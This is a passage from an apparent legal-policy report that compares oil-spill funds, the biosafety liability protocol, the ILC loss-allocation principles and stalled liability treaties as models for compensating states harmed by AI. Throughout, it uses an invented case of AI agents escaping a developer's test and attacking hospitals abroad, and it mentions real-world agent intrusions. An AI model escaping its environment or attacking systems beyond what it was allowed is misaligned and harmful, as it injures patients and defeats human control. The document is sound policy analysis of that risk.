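Sanctions on Russian oil have pushed much of that trade onto old tankers with unclear ownership and poor insurance, often called the shadow fleet. The IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) puts its size at 600 to 1,100 vessels. In January 2026, tugs had to help two such tankers that got into difficulty in the Mediterranean, one carrying 116,000 cubic metres of crude.

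The conventions contain no exemption for sanctioned oil. A senior official told Insurance Day (*Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill*) that the funds would probably have to pay for a spill from an uninsured ship unless hostilities caused it. Banking restrictions could still delay payment.

The barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago in February 2024. It had no insurer, and investigators have still not established who owned it. Angola detained a tug connected with the case, but the tug escaped. By the end of 2025 the IOPC Funds had nevertheless paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly 6.5 million US dollars).

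In 2021 tar washed up on Israel's coast, and experts could not prove which ship it came from. The Fund's executive committee still agreed to pay compensation, because the oil had probably come from a passing tanker. This decision is the most useful precedent for compensating victims of attacks by unidentified users of open-weight models.

Oil receivers pay when insurance fails, and they have little control over which ships other companies use. At the November 2025 meetings, Türkiye encouraged states to share lists of reliable insurers. Several delegations worried that a published list would go out of date or look like an endorsement, and most wanted the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, to handle it.

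The funds also face a political dispute over possible compensation for Russia. Two Russian tankers, both more than fifty years old, broke up near the Kerch Strait in December 2024. Russia is a member of the funds, but none of its ports received contributing oil in 2024, so its companies owe nothing for that year. In November 2025 its delegation had not decided whether to claim, according to the IOPC Funds, and Ukraine urged members not to let the system reward a state that disregards maritime safety. An AI fund could face the same dispute if a government that had refused to regulate its developers asked for compensation.

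### What would replace tonnes of oil?

A tonne of oil is a convenient basis for a levy because it arrives at a known port and is hard to hide. It is a poor measure of risk, since a refinery pays the same whether its oil came on a new ship or a rusting one. An AI fund could also choose a simple measure over an exact one. There are three obvious candidates:

| Basis | Who would report it | Advantage | Weakness |
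|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Data-centre and cloud companies | Includes internal tests that earn nothing | Developers can move the work to a non-member state |
| Revenue | Developers, through tax authorities | Auditors already check it | Misses unreleased systems and free open-weight models |
| Model use | Developers and cloud companies | Follows the customer, as the oil levy follows the port | No agreed unit, and private copies are invisible |

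Revenue from customers in member states is probably the best main basis for contributions to an AI compensation fund. Several governments already tax digital services according to where the users are, so the method is familiar. A smaller charge on computing power could cover developers that run large tests but sell little. A threshold like the oil funds' 150,000 tonnes would exempt small firms.

An AI compensation fund would need more than good faith to get members to report. At the end of 2025, 30 members of the 1992 Fund had not submitted all their oil reports, and the Dominican Republic was 26 years behind. If a state's reports or its companies' payments are at least two years late, the Fund delays compensation to that state's public authorities but still compensates private victims. Since 2023 the Fund has also been able to send invoices based on its own estimates.

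Because there are so few AI developers, the fund could lose a large part of its income if one of them failed to report. Cloud companies and developers should therefore report separately so that the fund can compare their figures.

### A levy on a handful of firms

The oil levy works partly because it is spread across many receivers, so none pays very much. Receivers in 59 territories reported 1.43 billion tonnes of oil for 2024, and India had the largest share, at 17 percent. If five AI developers instead had to raise 997 million dollars in equal shares, each would owe about 199 million. If the company that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would each owe about 249 million.

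Timing is a bigger problem than the amount. A tanker spill hardly affects demand for oil, so the companies that receive it can pay the following year. An AI catastrophe could cut every developer's revenue at once, through shutdowns or lost customers, just as their contributions came due. An AI fund should therefore collect at least part of the money in advance. Five firms paying 20 million dollars a year each would accumulate about 1 billion in ten years, before interest.

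If a few developers financed an AI compensation fund, each would have more influence over it than a single refinery has over the oil fund. A developer that pays a fifth of the budget could threaten to move to a non-member state. But a few firms that pay for each other's accidents also have a strong reason to demand better safety practices, unlike thousands of oil buyers. The fund should be able to recover money from a careless developer, because otherwise its competitors would subsidise the risks it took.

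### If a large payer's state stays out

The United States attends the oil fund's meetings only as an observer. It has a domestic fund and its own Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the Exxon Valdez spill. China applies the Fund Convention only in Hong Kong. The system survives without two of the world's largest oil importers because many other countries import oil too.

An AI fund that taxed developers where they have their headquarters would not survive a major state's absence so easily. If firms in a state that stayed out made up 60 percent of the levy base, the remaining firms would have to pay two and a half times as much to raise the same sum.

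The oil conventions apply their levy at the port of arrival, so oil shipped from a non-member country to India, a member, still generates a contribution. A levy on AI sales in member states would likewise reach an American or Chinese developer whose government had not joined. Members could also require foreign developers to prove they are insured before selling services in their markets, as they do with foreign tankers.

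The main obstacle is retaliation. Washington has threatened tariffs over digital services taxes, and it would probably view a levy paid mostly by American companies the same way. The insurance requirement also would not reach a developer that sold nothing in member states, even though its AI agents could attack those states over the internet.

### The invented example under this route

The oil conventions do not cover damage caused by software. If the twenty injured states had joined an AI version of them with all three layers and the same ceilings, State A and State B would not have needed to be members, because the funds pay according to where the damage occurs.

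If the company's liability were capped at the highest shipowner limit, it would pay about $119 million. The funds would bring the total to $997 million, so victims would recover 10 percent of their losses, half of what they would get by sharing the company's $2 billion. If the twenty states had joined only the first two layers, victims would recover less than 3 percent.

If the company had been reckless enough to lose its liability limit, it would owe the full 10 billion but could pay only 2 billion. The fund ceilings include what the liable party pays, so on a literal reading the funds would then owe nothing, and victims would recover 20 cents on the dollar. A treaty that added the 750 million SDR to the company's payment would raise this to 30 cents.

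The order of payment would also matter. If governments had suffered 4 billion of the losses and agreed to be paid last, the other victims would share the 997 million and recover about 17 cents on the dollar, while the governments would get nothing.

If an unknown person had run an open-weight model on rented servers, victims would still recover 10 cents, provided they could prove that an AI system covered by the treaty had caused the damage. Under the ordinary nuclear rules, they would recover nothing.

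Full compensation would require a ceiling of about 7.5 billion SDR, ten times the present one. Divided among five developers, that would be 2 billion dollars each.

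## Response duties and loss-sharing principles

The oil conventions mainly settle who pays after a spill. A treaty on genetically modified organisms and a set of principles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2006 also cover what the people in control of a dangerous activity must do while the harm is still spreading. Neither text creates a fund or guarantees a sum of money. But AI agents can do damage in many countries within hours, and a duty to stop them quickly might save victims more than a fund could pay later.

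### The treaty on living modified organisms

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol covers damage from living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds, that have crossed a border. States adopted it in October 2010 to supplement the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, the main treaty on moving such organisms between countries. It needed 40 ratifications and entered into force in March 2018. According to a Convention on Biological Diversity fact sheet, it has 41 parties, compared with more than 170 for the Cartagena Protocol. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export large quantities of modified crops, have ratified neither protocol.

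The *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011) defines damage as an adverse effect on the conservation and sustainable use of biological diversity, taking risks to human health into account. The effect must be measurable or observable, and significant. Significance depends on factors such as whether nature would recover within a reasonable time. An organic farmer who loses certification because modified pollen drifted into the field has lost money, but the loss may not count as damage if biodiversity is unharmed.

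If damage occurs, the operator must immediately inform the national authority, evaluate the damage and take response measures. It must also act when available information shows that damage is sufficiently likely without a timely response. The operator must first prevent or contain the harm, then restore what was there before or its nearest equivalent. If the authority decides that this is impossible, the operator can replace what was lost with something else, possibly in another place.

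The authority identifies the operator and decides which measures the operator must take. It has to give reasons, and the operator can ask for a review, but the review does not normally stop the authority from acting. The authority may also take the measures itself, particularly if the operator fails to, and recover the cost from the operator.

The nuclear conventions name one liable party in advance, whereas the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol defines an operator as anyone in direct or indirect control of a living modified organism. National law can include the developer, exporter, importer or carrier, so an importing country can choose a party within its jurisdiction. Its law must also cover organisms from states outside the protocol, so an importer cannot avoid responsibility on the ground that the exporter's state has not joined.

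Under the treaty, each country decides in its national law what counts as proof of causation, and it can add any exemption and cap the costs the operator has to repay. The authority may step in but does not have to. The treaty does not oblige foreign courts to enforce the authority's bill, so if the operator has no local assets, the country that suffered the damage will probably pay for the response.

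### Why compensation stayed with national law

When states negotiated the Cartagena Protocol, some proposed rules on civil liability. Others, mainly developed countries, argued that the issue was too complex and controversial to settle in the time available. They compromised by agreeing to negotiate it later. A working group started in 2004, and six years later the states that wanted international rules had secured a binding duty to take response measures but no compensation scheme.

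Article 12 of the supplementary protocol requires each party to aim for adequate rules on injury and property damage associated with the harm to biodiversity, but a party can comply by continuing to apply its existing law. If a party writes a special law, the law should address the standard of liability, the channelling of liability and the right to sue, but the party can decide how. The Convention on Biological Diversity's record of the talks shows that negotiators also worked on separate guidelines for civil liability.

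They reached a similar result on insurance. A country may require operators to carry financial security, but only in a way that respects its other international obligations, which for most countries include trade agreements.

Talks on AI could easily end the same way. The developers' home states would accept a duty to clean up much more readily than a common rule on damages, because it would leave their companies less exposed.

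### The companies' own contract

Around the time states concluded the treaty, six large biotechnology companies (BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta) set up their own scheme, the Compact. Mergers have since reduced the six to four. The Compact is a contract among its members that also lets states bring claims. Each member promises to take response measures or pay for them if its organism damages biodiversity, and to accept binding arbitration if it disputes a claim.

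A state that uses the Compact does not have to sue in the company's home courts or persuade the company's government to join a treaty. But it must prove that the member's organism caused the damage, and it can claim only for harm to biodiversity, so the scheme does not compensate farmers or patients.

Other industries have done something similar. *Insurance and Compensation Funds* mentions the Compact alongside the voluntary schemes that the oil transport industry ran before the present conventions. Companies in risky industries set up such schemes partly because the public accepts an activity more readily when money is available to deal with any harm.

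No government has publicly reported a claim under the Compact or an order to an operator under the supplementary protocol, so neither appears to have been used. This is weak evidence of how well either would work, because a lasting loss of biodiversity is hard to prove and to trace to one company's product.

An AI version of the Compact is more realistic than a treaty in the short term because a handful of frontier developers could sign it without parliamentary approval. It would also be more useful to a foreign government than a voluntary safety pledge because an arbitrator could order the company to perform. But it would not increase the company's ability to pay for damage, and the developers most likely to cause harm might not sign.

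### The 2006 principles

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) cover accidents that happen even though the state where the activity takes place, the "state of origin", has met all its duties of prevention. Under the principles, that state should ensure that victims abroad receive "prompt and adequate compensation".

The Commission chose the word "prompt" with slow lawsuits in mind. Its commentary cites the 13-year litigation over the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker that spilled its oil off France. Compensation can be "adequate" without being full, as long as it is neither arbitrary nor grossly disproportionate to the damage, and a negotiated lump sum is acceptable.

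The operator should be liable without proof of fault, for much the same reasons as in the space and nuclear treaties. The operator is whoever is in command or control of the activity at the time of the incident. It can be a parent company with actual control, or a state, but not an employee. In the invented example, the operator would be the company that ran the test.

Liability caps are acceptable, but the Commission warns that caps set too low could become a licence to cause injury and pass the real costs to others.

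The operator should also carry insurance or another financial guarantee that covers losses abroad. *Insurance and Compensation Funds* explains that insurers spread risk across many companies that do similar things, so a new industry with only a few participants, such as deep seabed mining, may be hard to insure. Frontier AI has the same problem.

In appropriate cases, an industry fund at the national level should back up the insurance. The Commission foresaw that some industries would be too small to finance one, and suggested that a tax on consumers of their products might then be necessary. If 100 million AI subscribers each paid $1 a month, a fund would collect $1.2 billion a year, and five rival developers would not have to pay for each other's accidents. The drawback is that customers would pay the same tax however careful their developer was.

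If these measures are not enough, the state of origin should ensure that additional money is available. According to the commentary, this does not directly require a government fund, and the state itself is not necessarily obliged to pay. The principles also set no amount. This is the weakest point for victims of a catastrophe, because this last layer of funding would have to cover most of the loss.

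Foreign victims should have access to remedies in the state of origin that are at least as good as those for local victims of the same accident. The Commission acknowledges that equal treatment has a limit. If a country's own citizens have poor remedies against AI developers, foreigners will too. States should also guarantee victims appropriate access to the information they need for their claims. This less prominent rule could be more valuable in AI cases, where that information would include the developer's logs.

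### What force the principles have

The Commission made the principles non-binding because different hazards need different arrangements and because a treaty would have required states to harmonise their national laws. It expected more governments to accept the content if they did not have to ratify it. It did not try to identify which parts already reflected customary law. A claimant could cite the principles to support an argument, but a tribunal would need another source for the obligation.

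The Commission recommended that the UN General Assembly endorse the principles and urge states to implement them. In December 2006 the assembly only "took note" of them, as it had done with the 2001 articles on prevention, according to a United Nations note by the Commission's former rapporteur on the subject.

States have debated both texts at intervals ever since. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) traces that year's debate to a 2019 resolution. As the title of the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* suggests, delegates in the assembly's legal committee could not agree whether to build a legal framework on the texts or leave them as non-binding standards. States have not turned these general principles into a treaty in almost twenty years, and AI is unlikely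 to lead them to adopt the whole set.

### Does AI harm have "physical consequences"?

The 2001 articles on prevention apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences", and the Commission gave the 2006 principles the same scope. It used the phrase to exclude harm from state policies on trade, money and similar matters. For example, if a central bank raises interest rates and a neighbouring economy shrinks, the neighbour has no claim under either text.

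That purpose supports including AI attacks, because testing AI agents is different from making monetary policy. If a company's agents disable a hospital or a power grid, patients may die and refrigerated medicines may spoil, and the principles cover death, injury and loss of property. The Commission also declined to list hazardous activities, because new technology would soon make any list incomplete, and it expressly included activities with a low probability of causing a disaster.

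The case against applying the Commission's rules to AI rests on the word "through" in the phrase "through their physical consequences", which describes how an activity causes harm as well as what the harm is. The Commission's 2001 commentary explained that the activity must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from this quality. For example, an accidental explosion at a weapons depot would count, because the material is explosive, but harm from using the weapons in a war would not. An AI agent that disabled a hospital would do so by sending instructions over a network, and no physical property of the data centre would do the damage. The treaties that the Commission used as models mostly concern hazards such as oil, radiation and hazardous waste.

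The narrow reading fits the commentary better, although a tribunal faced with deaths in twenty countries might well prefer the broad one. Purely economic harm, such as agents emptying bank accounts or crashing a stock market, would almost certainly fall outside the principles. An attack that erased hospital records without injuring anyone would be very hard to classify.

The definition of damage includes lost income that results from an injury or from damaged property. But for purely economic loss, the Commission expected only that "efforts would be made" to compensate the victim.

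The drafters of an AI treaty could leave the phrase out, since states are free to extend the principles to any activity. But they would need to replace it with another limit. Otherwise, a country could claim compensation because a cheap foreign AI service had put its translators out of work. A list of covered events, such as unauthorised access to computer systems, would probably work better than any general formula.

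### Shutdown, notice and repair

For AI, the response duties would come down to stopping the system, warning the people it threatens and repairing the damage.

**Shutdown** is easiest for the developer, which can end the agents' processes and cancel their access keys. If the developer fails to do this, someone else must be able to. Under the biosafety treaty, the authority can destroy the crop because the organism is usually in its territory. The twenty injured states could disconnect their own hospitals from the internet, but they would have no power over servers in State B.

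The 2006 principles are more useful here. Principle 5 requires the state of origin to ensure an appropriate response, if possible before the harm crosses a border. For AI this would mean a law that lets officials order a data centre to cut off a customer within hours. The order should normally cover only the escaped agents and the machines they use, because making the developer switch off a model that thousands of other organisations rely on could cause a second emergency.

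The duty to respond should arise when there is a "sufficient likelihood" of damage, the standard in the biosafety treaty. AI agents that had left their test environment would meet that standard before they reached a hospital.

**Notice** has to contain information people can use. The Commission expects the operator to describe the nature, time and exact location of an accident and the measures others could take to limit it. An AI developer would have to report which systems its agents had entered, which security holes they had used and which passwords they had stolen. The first warnings should go to security agencies in confidence, because a public list of unrepaired holes would help other attackers.

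A developer can report only what it knows. OpenAI took a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and during that week a duty to give immediate notice would have achieved little unless the company also had to monitor its agents and report any reasonable suspicion.

**Repair** means restoring data and replacing broken equipment. It should be easier to measure than an ecosystem's recovery, since a hospital knows which systems were running the day before the incident. The parties would still argue about cost. The Commission includes reasonable response and repair costs in its definition of damage and cites an American court that excluded "grossly disproportionate" spending. A hospital that replaced ten-year-old computers with new ones could probably not claim the full price.

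Under Principle 5, injured states must also take all feasible measures to limit the harm. In a 1997 judgment on a dam project between Hungary and Slovakia, the International Court of Justice referred to the idea that a state cannot claim compensation for losses it could have avoided. If a health ministry left its network connected for a day after receiving a warning, its state could lose part of its claim.

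### Open-weight models

The response duties fail most clearly when the agents run on an open-weight model. The developer can withdraw the model from its own website but cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. The 2006 principles define the operator as whoever controlled the activity at the time, which would be the person running the copy. If nobody can identify that person, only the governments involved have a duty to act.

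The biosafety treaty's wider definition of "operator" helps a little, because national law can include a developer that has direct or indirect control. It is doubtful that a developer keeps any control over a model after publishing it. If a court found that it did, an authority could make the developer pay for repairs, but could not make it recall the model, which would be impossible.

Modified organisms raise the same difficulty. Once a plant or a fish breeds in the wild, the company that made it cannot recall it, and the treaty requires only reasonable steps to contain the harm. For open-weight models, those steps would be locating the servers and taking them offline, publishing technical advice on how to recognise the attack, and repairing the security holes it used. The developer could help with the advice because it knows the model best. But another user could soon start the same attack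 from a different country.

### The invented example under this route

The existing texts would pay the twenty states nothing. Software is not a living organism, and the 2006 principles give nobody an enforceable claim.

Suppose instead that all 22 states had joined an AI treaty that combined the biosafety treaty's response duties with the 2006 principles. The company would be liable without proof of fault, and its 2 billion dollars would cover 20% of victims' losses. State A would have to ensure that more money was available. If it raised 1 billion from a tax on AI subscriptions and declared the result adequate, victims would recover 30%, and the treaty would contain no fixed sum they could cite to challenge that.

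The response duties could make a larger difference. Suppose the damage grew by 2 billion dollars a day for five days. If State B had cut off the servers after one day, losses would have been 2 billion dollars and the company could have paid them in full. After two days, victims would have recovered half their losses. Real losses could continue after the cutoff, since hospitals can take weeks to recover from an attack, but no fund in the earlier routes comes close to this effect.

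Claims for response costs would reduce what other victims recover. If the twenty governments spent $500 million on emergency work on top of the $10 billion in damage, and all claimants shared the company's $2 billion in proportion to their claims, each would recover 19% of its claim. If the governments were paid first, the other victims would recover 15%. The biosafety treaty gives authorities a right to recover their costs but does not rank that right against other claims, so an AI treaty would need to set the order of payment.

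If an unknown person had run an open-weight model on rented servers, State B could still shut the servers down once it had identified them. The twenty governments might try to bill the model's original developer for their 500 million dollars of emergency work, if their laws treated the developer as an operator and it had assets within their reach. Compensation for the other 10 billion dollars would depend on whether State A or State B was willing to pay.

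## Why many liability conventions never entered into force

An AI treaty would help the twenty injured states only if it had entered into force before the agents escaped. Governments spent years negotiating several liability conventions that have never entered into force, including some that needed very few states to join.

### How a treaty takes effect

Adopting a treaty only settles its text. A state that then signs must not undermine the treaty, but it does not yet have to pay anyone. That duty begins only once the state has ratified the treaty, usually after its parliament approves, and enough other states have done the same. The treaty's final articles set how many are needed.

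Some treaties take effect once a set number of states join. The 1993 Lugano Convention on dangerous activities needs only three, according to the Council of Europe, which drafted it. The 2005 annex on environmental emergencies in Antarctica, however, cannot take effect until all 28 states that took part in adopting it approve it.

Treaties with a compensation fund often add a size condition for entry into force. The convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) covers chemicals, liquefied gas and other dangerous cargo, and works much like the oil conventions. According to IMO's *HNS treaty to enter into force in 2027* (2026), twelve states had to join, four of them with large merchant fleets, and together they had to have received at least 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo in the previous year.

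The cargo condition protects the first members, because companies that receive the cargo finance the fund. The first eight states to join received about 22 million tonnes a year. If an accident had cost the fund 100 million SDR, companies there would have paid about 4.5 SDR per tonne, compared with about 2 SDR per tonne if members had received 49 million tonnes. But the condition also gives every government a reason to wait for larger countries to join first.

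A similar condition delayed the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation for nuclear damage. It needed only five states, but their reactors had to have a combined thermal capacity of at least 400,000 megawatts. The United States joined in 2008, but the total did not reach the threshold until Japan joined in 2015.

### The conventions that stalled

| Convention | Adopted | Ratifications needed | Obtained | Status in October 2026 |
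|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods by road, rail and river | 1989 | 5 | 1 | Not in force |
| Lugano, on dangerous activities | 1993 | 3 | 0 | Not in force |
| Basel protocol, on hazardous waste | 1999 | 20 | 12 | Not in force |
| Kiev protocol, on industrial accidents affecting shared rivers and lakes | 2003 | 16 | 1 | Not in force |
| Antarctic liability annex | 2005 | 28 | 19 by May 2024 | Not in force |
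| Montreal, on damage from aircraft to people on the ground | 2009 | 35 | Fewer than 35 | Not in force |
| HNS | 1996, revised 2010 | 12, plus fleet and cargo conditions | 13 | In force from 29 November 2027 |

The HNS Convention met its conditions for entry into force only in April 2026. Mondaq's *Malta And The HNS Convention* (2026) attributes the failure of the original 1996 text to problems with reporting cargo and collecting contributions, above all on liquefied natural gas. States revised the text in 2010, but only eight had ratified it by early 2026. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden joined together that April. They had received almost 28 million tonnes of cargo in 2025, according to MarineLink's *Hazardous Cargo Compensation Regime Close to Entry into Force* (2026), so the convention now had enough members and enough cargo.

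Even then, the treaty had to wait for its members' cargo reports. The IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026) gives 29 May as the date the final condition was met, when every member had submitted its report and the total came to 49,484,117 tonnes. Entry into force was set for 18 months later. Finland has since become the thirteenth member, and neither the United States nor China has joined.

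Other liability treaties were much quicker:

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Liability Convention | 1971 | 1972 | 1 |
| Joint Protocol linking the Paris and Vienna systems | 1988 | 1992 | 4 |
| First oil Civil Liability Convention | 1969 | 1975 | 6 |
| First oil Fund Convention | 1971 | 1978 | 7 |
| Biosafety supplementary protocol | 2010 | 2018 | 8 |
| Bunkers Convention, on ships' fuel oil | 2001 | 2008 | 7 |
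| Paris Convention | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| Nairobi Convention, on wrecks | 2007 | 2015 | 8 |
| Vienna Convention | 1963 | 1977 | 14 |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | 1997 | 2015 | 18 |

Most of the liability conventions that entered into force took between four and eight years to do so. The HNS Convention will have taken 17 years from the revised text and 31 from the original.

### What the treaties ask of companies and courts

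Legal scholars including Robin Churchill, Anne Daniel, Jutta Brunnée, Noah Sachs and Alan Boyle have studied why governments negotiate liability conventions but do not ratify them. The main explanations are broad definitions of damage, risks that insurers will not cover, conflict with national tort law (the rules on compensation for private wrongs), the absence of exporting states, the lack of a pressing disaster, and a preference for regulation.

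The Lugano Convention's breadth could well explain why it never entered into force. It covers many kinds of dangerous activity, including work with genetically modified organisms, and does not cap an operator's liability. The shipping treaties that took effect are narrower. A group of governments and shipping bodies notes in a paper for the IMO's legal committee (2026) that the Bunkers Convention leaves out death and personal injury, and that the wrecks convention covers only the cost of locating, marking and removing a wreck. The HNS Convention is broader, as it includes death and injury and covers more than 2,000 substances.

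Drafters also disagree about whether to cover environmental damage. Radovich's *Half Yearly Report of the Offshore Activities IWG 2023* describes a working group of maritime lawyers drafting a convention on offshore oil and gas accidents. A minority refused to include compensation for environmental damage and argued for following the oil and HNS conventions instead. The draft still lacked a definition of pollution damage.

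But a narrow treaty can also stall. The Antarctic annex makes operators pay for the emergency response they should have carried out, but not for damage, and it has not entered into force after 21 years. The Space Liability Convention, which sets no limit on liability, took effect within a year.

Insurance requirements explain some of the reluctance to ratify. The Basel protocol requires waste exporters to carry insurance, though Chile declared that exporters may still negotiate with importers over who bears the cost (UN Treaty Collection, *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements*). Ferrada and Caldera (2024) write in *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the annex on liability* that it is unclear whether the insurance planned for Antarctica will work.

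Companies and governments are more comfortable with treaties that reduce their liability. A table by UNECE (2008), the UN's economic commission for Europe, lists a 1988 convention that lets owners of river vessels limit their liability. It had been in force since 1997 and had four parties, including Germany. Liberia was the only party to the 1989 convention on dangerous goods, which would make carriers strictly liable and require them to insure. Germany signed that convention but never ratified it. Insurance problems cannot fully explain why states stay out of these treaties, because the Kiev protocol has liability limits that insurers could plan around, yet UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage* shows a single party.

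Treaties conflict most with tort law when they would replace a country's ordinary domestic rules. The Lugano Convention would have applied even to accidents that never crossed a border. Radovich reports that in 2015 the IMO's legal committee declined to take up offshore drilling because an important group of states considered it theirs to regulate, so his group limited its draft to cross-border pollution. The Montreal convention faces a milder version of the problem, since many countries already compensate people on the ground after a crash and would gain little by joining. However, the oil conventions replaced national tort rules in well over a hundred states. Governments seem willing to give up their own rules on a narrow subject such as tanker spills, especially when their citizens get access to a compensation fund in return.

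### Who would pay and who would benefit

The Basel protocol is the clearest case of exporting states staying out. It was meant to compensate people harmed by shipments of hazardous waste, many of which went from rich countries to poor ones. Ten European states, including Britain, France and Switzerland, signed it but have not ratified it. Colombia is the only signatory that has. The twelve parties include Botswana, Ethiopia, Ghana, Togo and Yemen. The protocol needs eight more parties to enter into force, and if all eight were developing countries, it would still bind none of the industrialised exporters it was written for.

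The Kiev protocol followed a disaster but still never entered into force. In January 2000, a dam at a Romanian gold mine released cyanide into rivers that flow into Hungary. Three years later, 22 states signed the protocol on the day they adopted it. Hungary ratified it in June 2004, but no other state has, including Romania. The spill led states to agree on a text and sign it, but only Hungary, the downstream victim, had a strong reason to ratify it.

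The oil conventions did enter into force. The 1967 wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon polluted both British and French beaches, and governments adopted the first oil convention two years later. A coastal country that imports oil can pay into the oil fund one year and claim from it the next. Neighbours that both have reactors are in a similar position, because either could cause an accident that harms the other. An upstream country on a river can pollute the country downstream but cannot expect to be polluted by it in return.

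This comparison explains the record better than the other theories, but it has exceptions. European countries send dangerous goods across each other's territory, so the 1989 convention should have appealed to them. They probably saw little need for it because their courts could already hear such claims. For environmental damage, the European Union instead adopted a 2004 directive that lets public authorities order polluters to prevent and repair harm but gives private victims no right to compensation. The biosafety negotiators later settled for a similar approach.

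The directive supports the idea that governments prefer regulation, and so do other treaties. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, reached 60 ratifications two years after it opened for signature, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. The Council of Europe's wildlife convention entered into force in less than three years, while its Lugano Convention has not gained three members in 33 years.

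Regulation also takes effect slowly when it costs exporters money. In 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention agreed to ban industrialised countries from exporting hazardous waste to developing ones, but the ban took effect only in 2019, according to SPREP's *MEA Factsheet*. The Council of Europe's 1998 convention on environmental crime never entered into force, although it needed only three members. Governments may be avoiding costly duties in general, with liability as the most obvious example.

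The treaties that succeeded usually gave the paying side something it wanted. Tanker owners got a cap on their liability and an insurance certificate that ports in every member state accept. Reactor suppliers got protection from lawsuits abroad. Waste exporters and upstream countries would have gained little from the conventions that never entered into force.

The Antarctic liability annex has not entered into force in large part because all 28 states must approve it, so any one of them can block it by failing to act. If the annex had needed 12 approvals, like the HNS Convention, it would have taken effect in 2014. In May 2024, nine of the 28 states had still not approved it, including the United States, China, India and Japan. Ferrada and Caldera blame dissatisfaction with the text, the cost of emergency responses and the low priority that governments give to Antarctica.

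### What the record predicts for AI

American and Chinese developers supply AI to much of the world, so ratification of an AI treaty could easily follow the same pattern as the Basel protocol. Countries that mainly use foreign AI would ratify the treaty, but the United States and China, whose ratification matters most, would not.

One reason for more optimism is that the exporters are also potential victims, since AI agents that escape from a test in one country could attack hospitals in the other or at home. In that respect AI is closer to nuclear power than to waste. But China has stayed out of even the nuclear liability treaties. Rivalry would also make each government reluctant to go first, because it would worry that its developers were paying for insurance and levies while the other's were not.

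The entry-into-force clause would determine which states could block an AI liability treaty. Suppose that firms in one rival state earned 60 percent of the world's frontier AI revenue, firms in the other 25 percent, and firms everywhere else 15 percent. If the treaty required members to account for 80 percent of that revenue, either rival could block it. At 70 percent, only the larger could. At 40 percent, the treaty could take effect without one of them, but if the larger stayed out, every other country would have to join. At 10 percent, it could take effect without both, but a few small firms would then have to finance the whole fund.

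A treaty would enter into force sooner if it required only a set number of ratifications. The biosafety protocol reached its required number without the largest exporters of genetically modified crops. An AI treaty on the same terms would probably take effect too, but most frontier developers would be outside it.

Drafters could avoid some known causes of delay. They could agree on how to measure the levy before adopting the treaty, instead of fixing the method fourteen years later as the HNS negotiators did. They could also exempt countries with no AI industry from paying. An amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, published by the UK government (2026), would do this for countries without reactors. A liability cap and a single court might persuade developers to support ratification.

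Even a well-drafted treaty adopted in 2028 would, at the usual pace, take effect between 2032 and 2036, and its definitions of frontier systems would be out of date by then. Individual states can act sooner by putting the rules into force in their own law. Six countries have done this with the Antarctic liability annex, although it does not yet bind them internationally.

### The invented example without State A

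If State A had signed an AI treaty but never ratified it, it would owe nothing under the treaty. Without another source of money, the victims would have only the company's 2 billion dollars.

A treaty modelled on the space convention could leave State B worse off. If State B and the twenty injured states ratified but State A did not, State B would owe the full 10 billion dollars and could not use the treaty to claim a contribution from State A. State B would therefore have good reason not to ratify before State A did. If other host countries reasoned the same way, the treaty might never take effect.

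An oil-style fund would avoid this problem because it does not need State A or State B as members. It would only need an entry-into-force clause that the twenty injured states could satisfy by themselves.

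## Why states seldom claim compensation for disasters from abroad

Even without an AI treaty, the twenty injured states could claim against State A or State B under general international law, as the United States did against Canada over the Trail smelter. Governments rarely make such claims, even after large disasters. After the Chernobyl explosion, the Sandoz chemical fire and the Baia Mare cyanide spill, no injured state brought a case against the country where the harm began. Australia has responded similarly to the OpenAI agent that broke into one of its government portals.

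### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Rain carried radioactive material onto farmland from Scandinavia to Wales, and governments restricted sales of milk, vegetables and meat.

Any of these governments could have argued that the Soviet Union had failed to prevent the harm and to warn them. Several, including Britain, Sweden and West Germany, reserved the right to claim. Under what is now Article 45 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can lose a claim by waiving it or by letting it lapse through its own conduct, and a reservation guards against this. None of these governments made a claim.

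The Soviet Union paid Western states nothing after the Chernobyl accident and argued that their precautions had been excessive. The argument had some merit, because the precautions varied widely. West Germany's federal advisers accepted 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse allowed only 20. If a farmer in Hesse threw away milk that measured 100, a tribunal would have had to decide whether the accident or the stricter limit had caused the loss. The same dispute could arise if a health ministry disconnected hospitals to protect them from escaped AI agents, and the agents never attacked those hospitals.

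Governments compensated their own farmers instead. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on almost 10,000 farms, some until 2012, and paid the owners. West Germany paid several hundred million marks, and Sweden and Norway compensated reindeer herders. More than 40 countries later even helped meet the cost, about 1.5 billion euros, of a new steel cover over the destroyed Chernobyl reactor.

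### The Sandoz fire, 1986

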